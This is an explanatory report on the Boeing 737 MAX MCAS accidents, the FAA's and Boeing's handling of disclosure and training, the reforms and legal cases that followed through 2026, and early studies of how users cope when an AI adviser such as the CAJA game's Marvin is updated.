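Extending the flaps had stopped MCAS, but the crew did not know it. They were working on the airspeed problem. On the captain's display, the red band marking speeds that were too low had risen to meet the band marking speeds that were too high, so no speed appeared safe. The first officer searched for the unreliable-airspeed checklist for over a minute, said there wasn't one, and then found it. During the search the flaps came back in, and the cockpit recorder picked up no discussion of it. MCAS started again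 at 4:54, as soon as the flaps were up.

MCAS then activated 21 times in a little over five minutes. The captain responded each time with the thumb switch, and his corrections kept the trim between about 4.5 and 6.3 units, where a lower number means more nose-down. The first officer read the checklist aloud and handled the radio. Controllers gave him eight heading instructions in about five minutes, and he answered one of them only after they had called him twice more. The captain asked a flight attendant to fetch an engineer who was travelling on board.

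The checklist was a correct response to the airspeed warnings, but it did not deal with the stabiliser. The crew had already told the controller they had a "flight control problem", but KNKT's account of the flight does not record either pilot proposing the runaway stabiliser procedure.

At 10:15 the captain asked the first officer to take over, and six seconds later the first officer said he had control. The trim was then at 5.4 units.

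| Seconds after he took control | Automatic nose-down trim | First officer's nose-up trim | Lowest trim reading | His pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 | – |
| 21 | 3 seconds | 1 second, then 4 | 2.9 | 65 lb |
| 33 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 49 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 | 93 lb |

The first officer trimmed the nose up for a total of 10 seconds, while the automatic system trimmed it down for 23 seconds. He told the captain twice that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was talking to a controller about altitudes, replied "it's ok". The recording ended 11 minutes and 21 seconds after the call to rotate, and all 189 people on board died.

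The first officer had spent the previous five minutes on the checklist and the radio, and nothing in KNKT's narrative suggests that the captain mentioned how often or how much he had been trimming. The first officer took over a task that had looked like ordinary flying while the captain was doing it. The captain's corrections had also hidden the problem from the controllers, who saw an aircraft roughly holding its altitude.

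KNKT listed nine factors that contributed to the crash (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). One was the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training, which KNKT wrote had made a proper response more difficult. Others included the miscalibrated sensor, the incomplete log, and weaknesses in the crew's flying and teamwork that instructors had noticed in training. News agencies overstated the finding in a story carried by Euronews (2019), which summarised KNKT as concluding that the crash happened because nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to a malfunction.

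### What pilots learned in November

Boeing and the FAA sent out three documents in five days. All three are described by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

| Date (2018) | Document | What it covered | Named MCAS? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November | Boeing's bulletin for the operations manual | Symptoms, and the existing runaway stabiliser procedure | No |
| 7 November | FAA emergency airworthiness directive | The same, with a warning of possible impact with the ground | No |
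| 10 November | Boeing's message to 737 operators | What MCAS is, what triggers it, how far it moves the stabiliser | Yes |

The bulletin described MCAS closely without naming it. Boeing wrote that bad angle-of-attack data could make the trim system move the stabiliser nose-down for up to ten seconds. The thumb switches would stop the movement, but it might restart five seconds after the pilot released them. Only the two cutout switches would end the cycle. A pilot who remembered this description would have recognised what happened to Lion Air 610.

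Boeing then listed nine signs that might accompany the fault, including the stick shaker, disagreeing speed and altitude readings, and an autopilot that would not engage. The House committee complains that the bulletin did not warn crews that they might face many alerts at once. That is a little unfair, since Boeing wrote that "some or all" of the signs could appear. But a list of nine signs, most of which also have other causes, does little to help a crew decide which one to deal with first.

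Boeing made a second disclosure in one entry in the list, writing that the AOA Disagree alert would appear "if the AOA indicator option is installed". For most airlines, this was the first hint that an alert in their manuals did not work on their aircraft, and it was easy to miss.

FAA engineers had included MCAS in a draft of the directive, but a manager removed it. Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA in 2019, later defended the decision to Congress. He wrote that the name appeared nowhere in pilots' documents, and that introducing it could have confused a crew in an emergency, when recognising a runaway stabiliser mattered more than working out its cause.

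This argument has some merit, because a pilot needs an action in the seconds after an upset, and the action was the same whatever moved the stabiliser. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who studies pilots' awareness of their situation, disagreed with him in evidence to the same committee. She argued that the directive left pilots with an inadequate mental model of MCAS. She also argued that crews would be slow to connect an MCAS fault with a typical runaway because the signs were so different, and pointed out that the FAA had not required any training.

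Her objection is stronger, because Dickson's argument assumes that the pilot has already made the diagnosis. The missing explanation also had practical value beyond diagnosis. Boeing wrote in its message of 10 November that MCAS operates only in manual flight with the flaps up, which the bulletin had left out. That fact would have explained to the Lion Air captain why his trouble stopped when the flaps came out.

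Boeing sent the message after many operators asked for information. It went to airlines and Boeing's field staff, so how much of it reached a given pilot depended on the airline. Newspapers reported the existence of MCAS within two days.

### The meeting in Fort Worth

On 27 November, Boeing officials met with the Allied Pilots Association, the union of American Airlines' 15,000 pilots. At the meeting, which someone recorded, one official called MCAS "just a little bit of software in the flight control system". The committee regards this description as technically accurate but misleading.

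In an exchange about the single sensor, a Boeing official denied that one failure could bring down the aircraft, saying that the trained pilot was part of the system and would step in. He also argued that the procedure was the same whatever caused the runaway. A union official replied, of the Lion Air crew, that "these guys didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane".

Both men were describing the same design. Boeing had counted on pilots as the backup for MCAS but had not told them about it. The union wanted pilots to be told about software that could take control away from them, not about every line of code.

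Boeing told the union that a software fix would take perhaps six weeks. Its officials did not mention the test pilot who had needed more than ten seconds to stop a simulated runaway, and the committee could not tell whether they knew about him.

### An estimate of 15 more crashes

A week later, on 3 December, FAA staff estimated how many more MAX aircraft would crash if nobody changed MCAS. They assumed:

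- a fleet that would eventually reach 4,800 aircraft, over a 30-year life;
- that pilots had the information in the emergency directive;
- that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly to a false activation;
- that each crash would kill everyone on board and, for every 100 of them, five people on the ground.

An FAA analysis projected more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over the life of the 737 MAX fleet if the flight-control software was not fixed. An FAA review board in Seattle saw the figures on 11 December. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, which the agency expected by July 2019.

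The committee presents this as a prediction of one crash every two years, which makes the decision look reckless. The immediate risk looked much smaller to anyone who accepted the assumptions, because few MAX aircraft were flying yet. If 4,800 aircraft each flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would be one for every 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft. Some 350 aircraft flying for seven months add up to about 200 such years, so the chance of a crash before July would be about 2%. (This is a rough calculation from the published figures and not the FAA's own.)

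The estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail. If it scales with that number and half of all crews would fail, the expected number of crashes before July rises from 0.02 to about one. By December 2018, two airline crews had faced a false activation. One crew died, and the other needed help from a third pilot. Neither crew had seen the directive, so their experience could not simply replace the assumption, but it gave the FAA little reason to be confident that 99% of pilots would succeed.

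The committee could not find out which senior officials saw the estimate. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, said he wasn't familiar with its details and defended the decision by saying that pilots "are part of the system". In February 2019 he and his colleagues described the Lion Air accident to the committee's leaders as a one-off. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387.

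### Level A, nine days before the second crash

Boeing also had to propose training for the revised software. On 30 January 2019 it asked for Level A, the lowest level, which pilots complete by reading. It repeated its view that it had been right to leave MCAS out of the manual and the differences tables.

The FAA official who chaired the board for the 737 replied on 1 March. He reminded Boeing that it had originally described MCAS to his office as working far outside normal flight. He agreed to evaluate the proposal but doubted that the change met Level A, which requires that pilots could forget a change and still fly safely. The simulator evaluation was scheduled for 13 March in Miami.

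### Ethiopian Airlines 302

Flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on the morning of 10 March with 157 people on board. The captain had about 8,100 flying hours and the first officer 361. Less than a minute after the take-off roll began, the left angle-of-attack reading jumped to about 75 degrees while the right one stayed near 15. The first investigation document, the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau Preliminary Report* (2019), gives the following sequence, timed here from the sensor's failure:

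- **At once:** The captain's stick shaker started, and it continued almost to the end.
- **About 0:40:** After two failed attempts, the captain got the autopilot to engage. It held for about half a minute, during which the crew retracted the flaps.
- **1:16:** With the autopilot off, MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds, from 4.6 units to 2.1. The captain trimmed back only a little.
- **1:36:** MCAS activated again and took the trim down to 0.4. The crew brought it back to 2.3.
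- **About 1:50:** The first officer called for the cutout switches and the captain agreed. A third MCAS command a few seconds later had no effect.
- **About 3:00:** The captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer said it was not and asked if he could try it by hand. The captain told him to try, and a few seconds later the first officer said that this was not working either.
- **About 4:30:** The electric trim responded again, to two short nose-up presses, so somebody must have restored the power. MCAS then moved the stabiliser nose-down for five seconds.

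The aircraft dived into the ground less than half a minute after that last movement.

The crew followed the bulletin's instructions. They identified a stabiliser problem within 35 seconds of the first activation, while the stick shaker rattled and the ground-proximity system warned that they were sinking. But when they switched off the stabiliser's motor, the stabiliser was at 2.3 units, only halfway back to where it had started, and both pilots had to pull hard to hold the nose up. The engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft exceeded its speed limit, which made the hand wheel harder to turn.

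Boeing's bulletin said pilots could use the electric trim to take the load off the column before moving the cutout switches. But it presented this in a note as an option, without explaining that the manual trim wheel might become immovable if they didn't. A pilot who read the note in November and had never felt the wheel jam had little reason to remember it in March.

Other countries began grounding the MAX the next day. The FAA said it had no data to justify doing the same. On 13 March, the day of the planned training evaluation, Boeing showed FAA officials overlaid flight traces from the two accidents. It also reported that investigators had found a part in the wreckage showing that the flaps were up, as they had to be for MCAS to act. The FAA grounded the MAX that day.

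### The argument about the pilots

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau took almost four years to finish its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). The report attributes the accident to repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, which was acting on a bad sensor reading, and describes the activation as unrecoverable. Flightradar24 noted that the probable cause focused solely on MCAS.

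The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had commented on a draft of the Ethiopian report, but the final version left its comments out. The board then published them itself, a step it called unusual (NTSB, 2022). It accepted that MCAS belonged in the probable cause but objected to the word "unrecoverable", arguing that a crew following the existing procedures could have saved the aircraft. It also thought the airline had not prepared its pilots to use the information from November 2018. In further comments, NTSB (2023) disputed several other findings, including the Ethiopian explanation of why the sensor failed. The board thought something had struck the sensor, probably a bird.

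French investigators, who had read out the flight recorders for Ethiopia, agreed with much of the technical analysis. Their criticism, published alongside BEA's *Safety Investigation into the Accident to the Boeing 737 Registered ET-AVJ* (2023), focused on the period before MCAS first activated. The stick shaker was active and the airspeeds disagreed, but the captain kept trying to engage the autopilot, and neither pilot started the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which calls for a fixed power and pitch setting. If they had, the aircraft would have been slower when the stabiliser moved, and the hand wheel would have been easier to turn.

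The disagreement matters less than its tone suggests. "Unrecoverable" can't be right for the whole flight, since the crew from Denpasar recovered from a similar fault. It may well be right for the last two minutes, when the aircraft was flying too fast for the pilots to turn the trim wheel by hand and the only quick way to move the stabiliser was to restore electric trim, which also reactivated MCAS. The French point about engine power is fair too, although the Ethiopian investigators found that the same faulty sensor had disturbed the autothrottle, so the pilots were not the only reason the power stayed high.

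Others blamed the pilots more bluntly. In April 2019 Muilenburg said they had not "completely" followed the procedures Boeing had provided. Chesley Sullenberger, the airline captain who landed an aircraft on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that the startle of such an emergency is "real and it is huge". The committee also cites a 2016 dissertation by Michael Gillen at the University of North Dakota, which found that pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities after a startling event. By that standard, the Ethiopian crew, who reached the right switches in 35 seconds, performed normally and perhaps well, though Boeing had assumed four seconds.

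Crew performance therefore contributed to both the Indonesian and Ethiopian crashes. But the NTSB's argument does not justify Boeing's safety case. If a single failed sensor could cause a crash unless two startled pilots took the right steps in the right order, the design should have allowed for their mistakes.

### Would telling the pilots have been enough?

| Flight | What the crew could have known about MCAS | What they did | Outcome |
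|---|---|---|---|
| Denpasar to Jakarta | Nothing | Used the cutout switches, with a third pilot's help | Landed |
| Lion Air 610 | Nothing | Never used the cutout switches | Crashed |
| Ethiopian 302 | The airline had the bulletin, the directive and Boeing's message | Used the cutout switches within 35 seconds, with the stabiliser still badly out of position | Crashed |

Disclosure would probably have given the crew of Lion Air 610 a better chance. They had more than nine minutes between the first activation and the crash, and the captain had the aircraft under control for most of that time. He did not know that the stabiliser would keep moving until he switched it off, or that extending the flaps would stop it, and a short note could have told him both. But the pilots were also slow to find a checklist they did know about, so they might not have used a bulletin in time.

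Flight 302 comes closest to a test of disclosure, and the result was mixed. The information seems to have helped the crew diagnose the problem, which the Lion Air crew never did, but it did not help them enough with what came after. Three flights are a very small sample, and they differed in more than what the pilots knew. The Ethiopian aircraft had a far larger sensor error, was flying faster, and took off from an airport about 7,600 feet above sea level, all of which left the crew less margin.

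The Ethiopian crew lacked practice. A simulator session could have shown them how far the stabiliser travels in nine seconds, why they should trim all the way back before using the cutout switches, and how heavy the wheel gets at high speed. Pilots learn these things by handling the controls, and neither the FAA nor Boeing required anyone to practise them before March 2019. Daniel Carey, the president of the Allied Pilots Association, listed three separate failures when he testified that June: the system relied on one sensor, pilots were not told it existed, and they were not thoroughly trained for its malfunction.

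Even with good training, some crews would have reacted too slowly. The FAA's own optimistic estimate was one in 100. Comparing the plane's two sensors would have been a surer remedy. On both accident flights, the left and right readings differed from the first moments in the air, by about 21 degrees in Indonesia and nearly 60 in Ethiopia. If the MAX had compared them, as Boeing's tanker did, it could have ignored the bad reading, and neither crew would have needed to know anything about it.

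## What aviation changed after the 737 MAX, 2019–2026

The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. MCAS now compared readings from both angle-of-attack sensors, and US airline pilots had to train on the revised aircraft before carrying passengers in it. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that would have prevented Boeing from leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Several rules the law called for were late or still missing in 2026. Two cases from 2025 show how a changed aircraft can still surprise its crew.

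### Conditions for the MAX's return

The FAA (2020) named seven safety problems that Boeing had to fix, and most of the fixes changed the aircraft.

| Problem | Fix | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS relied on one sensor | MCAS ignores a sensor that differs from the other by more than 5.5 degrees | Design |
| MCAS started again after each correction | One activation for each period of high angle of attack | Design |
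| Repeated movements could overpower the pilot | A limit that leaves enough control through the column alone | Design |
| Crews could not recognise and manage the failure | Eight new or revised procedures, and training | Pilots' knowledge |
| The AOA Disagree alert was missing from most aircraft | The alert works on every MAX | Design, which now matched the manual |
| A rare computer fault could also run the stabiliser away | The two flight control computers check each other's trim commands | Design |
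| A repair shop had miscalibrated Lion Air's sensor | An independent check after repair, and a test of both sensors on every aircraft | Maintenance |

The first fix alone would have prevented MCAS from activating on either accident flight. The second ended the cycle in which using the pilot's thumb switch reset MCAS and let it activate again. MCAS can now reactivate only after the angle of attack has come back down.

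Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong but not which one, so the software has to stop relying on both when they disagree. Pilots must therefore sometimes fly without MCAS. The FAA wrote that the MAX would not meet its rules on column feel without MCAS, but its tests found the aircraft's basic stall behaviour acceptable whether or not MCAS was working.

Boeing and the FAA found the rare computer fault while reviewing the whole trim system. It had played no part in either crash, but stopping it depended on a quick response from the crew. The FAA therefore began to require that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight not depend on how promptly the crew carries out a procedure. For this system, at least, regulators and manufacturers no longer had to argue over whether crews would respond in four seconds or ten.

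The FAA also made every compliance decision on the redesign itself, whereas it had delegated most of the original certification plans to Boeing. More than 40 FAA staff worked on the review full time. Airline pilots with varied experience flew simulated failures alongside Boeing's pilots, a broader group than the two test pilots used in 2012.

The review also covered the hand wheel that pilots use to trim the stabiliser. Boeing used a mock-up to measure how hard pilots could turn it, and showed that the forces met the rules up to the aircraft's maximum operating speed. The Ethiopian crew was flying faster than that, so the tests don't show that they could have trimmed by hand. The FAA addressed their situation by stopping the stabiliser from getting so far out of position.

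Boeing had asked for only Level A training, but the final requirement for US airline pilots included ground lessons and simulator flying. Regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union tried out the programme with airline crews at London's Gatwick Airport. Pilots still needed this training after the software was improved, because a failed sensor could still set off the stick shaker and make the two airspeed displays disagree. The eight procedures covered unreliable airspeed and disagreeing instruments as well as a runaway stabiliser.

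The FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020) dates the end of the grounding to 18 November 2020, but US airlines could not resume flying the plane that day. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) ordered owners to install the new software and revise the flight manual first. FAA staff would also inspect in person each MAX built during the grounding, although they could have delegated this work. Other countries made their own decisions, and the FAA could only recommend that they adopt its training requirements.

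### What the 2020 Act requires

President Trump signed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act on 27 December 2020. Its disclosure rules, in Title 49 of the U.S. Code, seem to be a response to MCAS. The FAA must require airliner makers to report how a system works and how it can fail if, without a command from the crew, it can operate a critical flight control or change the aircraft's path or speed. Makers must also report any poor handling that they rely on software to correct.

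Two further duties address the failure of March 2016, when Boeing's managers expanded MCAS while a colleague was describing the old version to the FAA. A manufacturer must report any design change that would materially alter its earlier submissions. The FAA must ensure that the flight manual, and the crew's operating manual where appropriate, describe each such system and explain what to do if it malfunctions.

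The FAA can fine a company up to $1 million for each knowing violation. A single fine looks small beside Boeing's contract with Southwest, which put $1 million at stake on every aircraft delivered. A company that hid one system on a fleet of 100 could be fined up to $1 million or up to $100 million, depending on whether the FAA counted one violation or one per aircraft. A separate provision does count by aircraft, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each one that a manufacturer knowingly presents for certification when it doesn't match the approved design. That provision could have applied to the MAXs that Boeing continued to deliver with an inoperative AOA Disagree alert.

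The Act also requires the FAA to revoke the airline transport licence of anyone who, acting for a manufacturer, knowingly makes a false statement about the information covered by the disclosure rules. An employee who passed on an outdated description in good faith would keep the licence, and catching the error would depend on the company's duty to report changes.

On pilots' reactions, Congress gave the FAA two years to write new rules for changes to existing airliners. Under them a maker would have to:

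- assess the safety of each significant change using realistic pilot response times;
- update the assessment whenever it made another significant change;
- give the FAA the data and assumptions behind it.

Boeing had fallen short on each point with MCAS. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021), a study for Congress, adds that the FAA may not hand certain safety decisions to manufacturers until it has checked the underlying assumptions about human behaviour.

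The Act is less definite about old designs. A manufacturer can get a new variant approved by amending the certificate of an older aircraft, as Boeing did for the MAX. It needs a new certificate only if the changes are so extensive that the FAA would have to check compliance almost from the beginning. Congress told the FAA to work out how far certain features, including a physical change that makes an aircraft depend on new software for acceptable handling, should rule out an amendment. It also asked the agency to consider an age limit after which nobody could amend a certificate. Swedish investigators had asked for limits on such amendments in 1993, after the SAS crash.

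### How much of the Act was working by late 2026

The deadlines slipped, in some cases by years.

| Subject | Deadline in the Act | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Describing automatic flight-control systems in manuals | None | A duty on the FAA since December 2020 |
| Reporting those systems to the FAA | None for the main duty | Rule proposed in January 2024; no final rule apparent |
| Realistic pilot response times | December 2022 | General safety-assessment rule revised in 2024, mainly for another purpose |
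| Amending old designs | Rulemaking to begin by December 2022 | Committee still making recommendations in July 2026 |
| Safety management by manufacturers | About January 2023 | Final rule in effect since 28 May 2024 |

The FAA's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024), a proposed rule, would make manufacturers put the required safety-critical information into a certification plan and keep the plan current. Companies that already held certificates would have 90 days to report any of this information they knew but had not submitted. The FAA expected the extra cost to be minimal because its existing practices already covered most of these requirements. That may be true of most projects, but the MAX was also certified under those practices.

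The FAA does not appear to have issued a final rule. The statutory duty still exists, but without one, no regulation sets the form or timing of these reports. Congress amended this part of the law again in May 2024 (*49 U.S.C. Chapter 447*), so some details may differ from the 2020 text.

The position on pilot response times is less clear. In 2024 the FAA finished revising its general standard for safety assessments. According to its 2024 proposal on disclosure, one aim of the revision was to protect aircraft from pairs of failures in which the first goes undetected until the second occurs. That protection is useful, but it addresses a different problem from the assumption that a startled pilot will act in four seconds.

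Reform of the rules for old designs has moved slowest. The FAA set up an advisory committee of industry members in April 2024, more than a year after the deadline for starting a rule. The *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Extension Charter* (FAA, 2026) extended the committee until 15 July 2026 and still tasked it with evaluating the need for a new rule. A week before that date, the committee submitted its *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (FAA, 2026), much of which is about definitions.

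Under one proposal, the FAA would decide whether an aircraft needs a new certificate by comparing the finished product with a set reference design. If the reference is old enough, this should catch the total effect of small changes that a manufacturer makes over decades. Another proposal could make newer rules less likely to apply. The FAA can currently consider how much the rules have changed when it judges whether a design change is "significant", a lesser category that usually brings in newer rules. The committee would stop it from doing so.

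Congress later relaxed one part of the Act, which barred the FAA from certifying airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern alerting system. Such a system helps the crew decide which of several warnings to deal with first. The 737 doesn't have one, and Boeing had not yet obtained approval for the smallest and largest versions of the MAX. Days after the deadline passed, Congress exempted them but required other improvements to the MAX's sensors and warnings. The exemption kept the MAX cockpit similar to that of older 737s, which many MAX pilots also fly. But it also left MAX crews to sort through simultaneous alarms by themselves, a difficulty that had contributed to the Lion Air crash.

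The FAA (2024) now also requires aircraft manufacturers to have a safety management system, a company-wide set of procedures for finding and dealing with risks. Elias notes that the Act required a confidential channel for employees to report hazards, with summaries going to the FAA at least twice a year. A question like the one in the 2015 email about MCAS's single sensor might reach the FAA this way, if the engineer thought it serious enough to report and the summary kept enough of the detail.

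### The criminal case against Boeing

On 7 January 2021, seven weeks after the MAX returned, the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. It agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing met certain conditions. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had given misleading information about MCAS to the FAA group responsible for pilot training. The case was about an undisclosed change, and prosecutors did not charge the company with causing the deaths.

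Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion to compensate airlines and $500 million for the families of the people killed. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, about a tenth of the total.

Prosecutors charged only one person, Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot who had asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the manual. A Texas jury quickly acquitted him of wire fraud in March 2022. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the larger version of MCAS and that he was a scapegoat. The acquittal doesn't prove that account, but the records that House investigators collected are consistent with it and never established that he knew about the larger version.

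On 5 January 2024, two days before Boeing's deferred prosecution agreement with the US Justice Department was due to expire, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. In May the department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December, objecting to how the parties would choose an independent monitor and to the small role they left for the court.

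In May 2025, under a new administration, prosecutors offered to dismiss the case if Boeing paid or invested about $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million more for the families and $455 million for its own compliance and safety work. Many relatives opposed the offer. O'Connor disagreed with the government that dismissal served the public interest, but he granted it on 6 November 2025 because he thought the law gave him no power to refuse. Relatives then asked a federal appeals court to reverse his decision.

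The deterrent effect of the criminal case is hard to assess. Boeing paid a great deal, but most of it went to customers and families who had claims against it anyway. The company was never criminally tried, and no one was convicted. A manager deciding today whether to report a software change has more reason to think about the 20-month grounding, which cost Boeing far more than the penalty.

### Smoke from an engine device

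On 18 June 2025 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) issued urgent recommendations about the load reduction device in the MAX's engines. If a bird strike or a broken blade leaves the engine's front fan badly out of balance, the device lets part of the fan's support give way, which reduces the shaking that reaches the aircraft. This can also release oil into the hot interior of the engine. The MAX takes its cabin air from the engines, so smoke from the burning oil can reach the people on board.

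Smoke had entered 737s twice in 2023, both times on Southwest flights that hit birds after take-off. In March, on a flight leaving Havana, it entered the passenger cabin. In December, on a flight leaving New Orleans, it filled the cockpit, and the captain had trouble seeing the instruments. Both aircraft landed safely. Where the smoke goes depends on which engine it comes from, because the left engine on a 737 mainly supplies air to the cockpit.

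The device had worked as intended, and the smoke was a side effect. A crew can stop the smoke by shutting off the air supply from the damaged engine, so it helps to know in advance that smoke may follow a bird strike and where it will come from. Boeing warned airlines after the two flights, but the NTSB still asked the FAA to make sure airlines told their pilots, and to require a permanent fix once one was ready. Boeing and the engine's maker, CFM International, were working on software that would close the air valve automatically.

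Boeing handled this engine hazard better than MCAS because it warned pilots before anyone died. But pilots learned of the hazard only after two crews had encountered it. The engines are among the main differences between the MAX and the older 737, and nothing in the cockpit would have shown pilots that the device existed.

The 2020 Act would probably not have helped them. It requires manuals to cover systems that operate the flight controls or change the aircraft's path or speed on their own, which a breakaway support inside an engine doesn't do. A manufacturer also has to tell the FAA about any failure it expects to be hazardous or catastrophic, but that information goes to the regulator, and only if the manufacturer has recognised the danger.

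### The A320 rollback

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched nose-down with the autopilot engaged. It lost little height, but the movement injured people in the cabin. The crew diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital.

Airbus traced the event to one of the elevator and aileron computers, which turn commands from the pilots or autopilot into movements of the control surfaces. On 28 November it announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in computers running a recent software version, L104. A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory, and aircraft computers need protection against this because more such particles reach cruising altitude than the ground. Some space weather specialists doubted the explanation because solar activity had been ordinary on the day of the event. They suggested a cosmic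 ray from further away, which would not have changed the remedy for airlines.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued an emergency directive the same day. It warned that in the worst case the elevators could move without a command and stress the aircraft beyond what its structure could bear. Airlines had to replace the affected computers or return to the previous version, L103+, before each aircraft's next normal flight.

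About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, more than half of the A320 family in service. On most of them engineers could reload the old software in a few hours. Early estimates were that about 1,000 older aircraft would need new hardware, which would take much longer, though the final number was smaller. Airlines cancelled flights over the busy US Thanksgiving weekend. By 1 December Airbus had fewer than 100 aircraft left to modify.

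The order came 29 days after the JetBlue flight. The FAA acted faster after the Lion Air crash, issuing an order within nine days, but that order only gave pilots instructions for handling the fault and did not remove it from the aircraft.

Airlines flying the Airbus could also return at once to L103+, an approved earlier version with a long record in service. Boeing had no earlier version to restore. The MAX had carried MCAS since it entered service and did not meet certification rules without it, so Boeing had to design and certify a new version.

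The A320 case differs from most of the surprises in the cockpit surveys because a version change introduced a fault, and the pilots had not misunderstood the automation. A bulletin describing L104 could not have prepared them for a flipped bit. The weakness appeared only under rare conditions, and whoever approved the update had not found it.

### How the system catches a change, and what gets past it

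Aviation can now find a bad change, identify the aircraft that have it and force every operator to act. Elias describes the usual process. Airlines and repair shops must report serious failures and defects to the FAA, which collects the reports in a central database and looks for trends. The agency also gets voluntary reports from pilots, results from its own inspections and findings from accident investigators. When it decides that a fault makes an aircraft type unsafe, it issues an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order that owners must follow before flying the aircraft again or by a set deadline.

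The A320 directive could name one software version and its replacement because airlines record which computers and software each aircraft carries. US airlines must also record which directives they have carried out on each aircraft. A fleet can still have a mixture of versions, as the 737-300 fleet did in the early 1990s, but the airline can find out which version each aircraft has.

Reporting begins with someone noticing a fault and describing it adequately. The captain of the Lion Air flight from Denpasar left the most useful facts out of his log. A change that makes the aircraft behave slightly differently without causing a failure may not be reported at all.

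The next step is to judge the risk, and that judgement can be wrong even when the facts are available, as it was when the FAA let the MAX keep flying after the Lion Air crash. Congress asked for more realistic assumptions in manufacturers' safety assessments. According to Elias, the Act also provides for a review of the FAA's own method for estimating risk in the fleet.

Differences that a manufacturer considers unimportant remain the hardest to catch, because the manufacturer still draws up the list that the training board starts from. The Act makes it much riskier to leave an automatic flight-control system off that list, but the manufacturer can still omit other changes, such as new engine parts or a revised message format, if nobody expects them to matter to a pilot.

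Pilots who are surprised by the automation could supply some of this missing information, since they are the first to encounter the differences. If their reports to the voluntary database included the software version and whether it had changed recently, analysts could start to look for updates that made surprises more common.

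## First studies of AI systems that changed under their users, 2019–2024

In 2019, computer scientists changed a simple AI adviser partway through a study to see how its users would cope, which none of the aviation studies described so far had done. They found that a more accurate version could leave users worse off than no update. In 2023, changes to two real products, the language model GPT-4 and the companion app Replika, let researchers study something closer to ordinary use, though with far less control.

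### Learning when an adviser is wrong

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) used an online game called CAJA to study how people learn an AI system's weak spots. The player labels objects on an assembly line as defective or not. For each object, the player can accept an AI adviser's recommendation or press a Compute button that always gives the right answer but earns nothing. Accepting good advice earns 4 cents, and accepting bad advice loses 16.

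Marvin's mistakes followed a rule. For example, it might be wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. The researchers assigned the true labels at random, so players could not learn to spot a defective object themselves. Players could learn only when to distrust Marvin, and only from the result of each round.

On average, players learned when to override Marvin. In one game, where Marvin failed on small circles, a player first learned to override it on small red ones, then made several mistakes on small blue ones. After about 45 rounds, the player worked out that colour was irrelevant and made few mistakes from then on.

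Players scored higher when one short rule described Marvin's errors than when two rules did. They also coped when Marvin was wrong on only some of the objects the rule covered, as long as it was always right on objects outside the rule. When Marvin also failed on 15% of the objects outside the rule, the share of players making the best choice stayed near half however long they played. A chatbot's mistakes probably resemble this last case more than a simple pattern like "always wrong about small circles".

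The researchers hired 25 workers for each version of the game through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who clicked at random. This probably also removed some honest players who never found the rule, so the results may make learning look easier than it is.

### An update halfway through the game

The same group reported the update experiment in a short workshop paper (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*). Players labelled 150 objects with a Marvin that was right 80% of the time. After the 75th object, the researchers replaced it with one that was right 85% of the time.

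Some players got a new Marvin whose mistakes were a subset of the old ones. For example, if it used to fail on all blue squares, it might now fail only on small blue squares. Others got a Marvin that failed on objects it used to get right. A third group got an improved Marvin whose rule for failing had not changed.

The compatible update raised players' scores. The incompatible update lowered them below what players had scored with the old, less accurate version of the AI, Marvin, because players had to learn a new rule and lost points for mistakes while learning it. Their performance then stabilized.

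This result depended largely on the game's payoffs. A player who knew exactly when to trust Marvin would earn 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it, a gain of 15 cents over the remaining 75 objects. Accepting one wrong answer cost 16 cents, so a single mistake caused by the change cancelled the whole gain. In a longer game, or one with smaller penalties for mistakes, players who learned the new rule would have earned more with the update than without it.

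The workshop paper presents the outcome as a graph, without giving the number of players or the size of the loss. It also does not report whether players knew that Marvin had changed, so the experiment cannot show how much an announcement would have helped.

### The compatibility score

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, introduced a measure for this problem. The compatibility of an update is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

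compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

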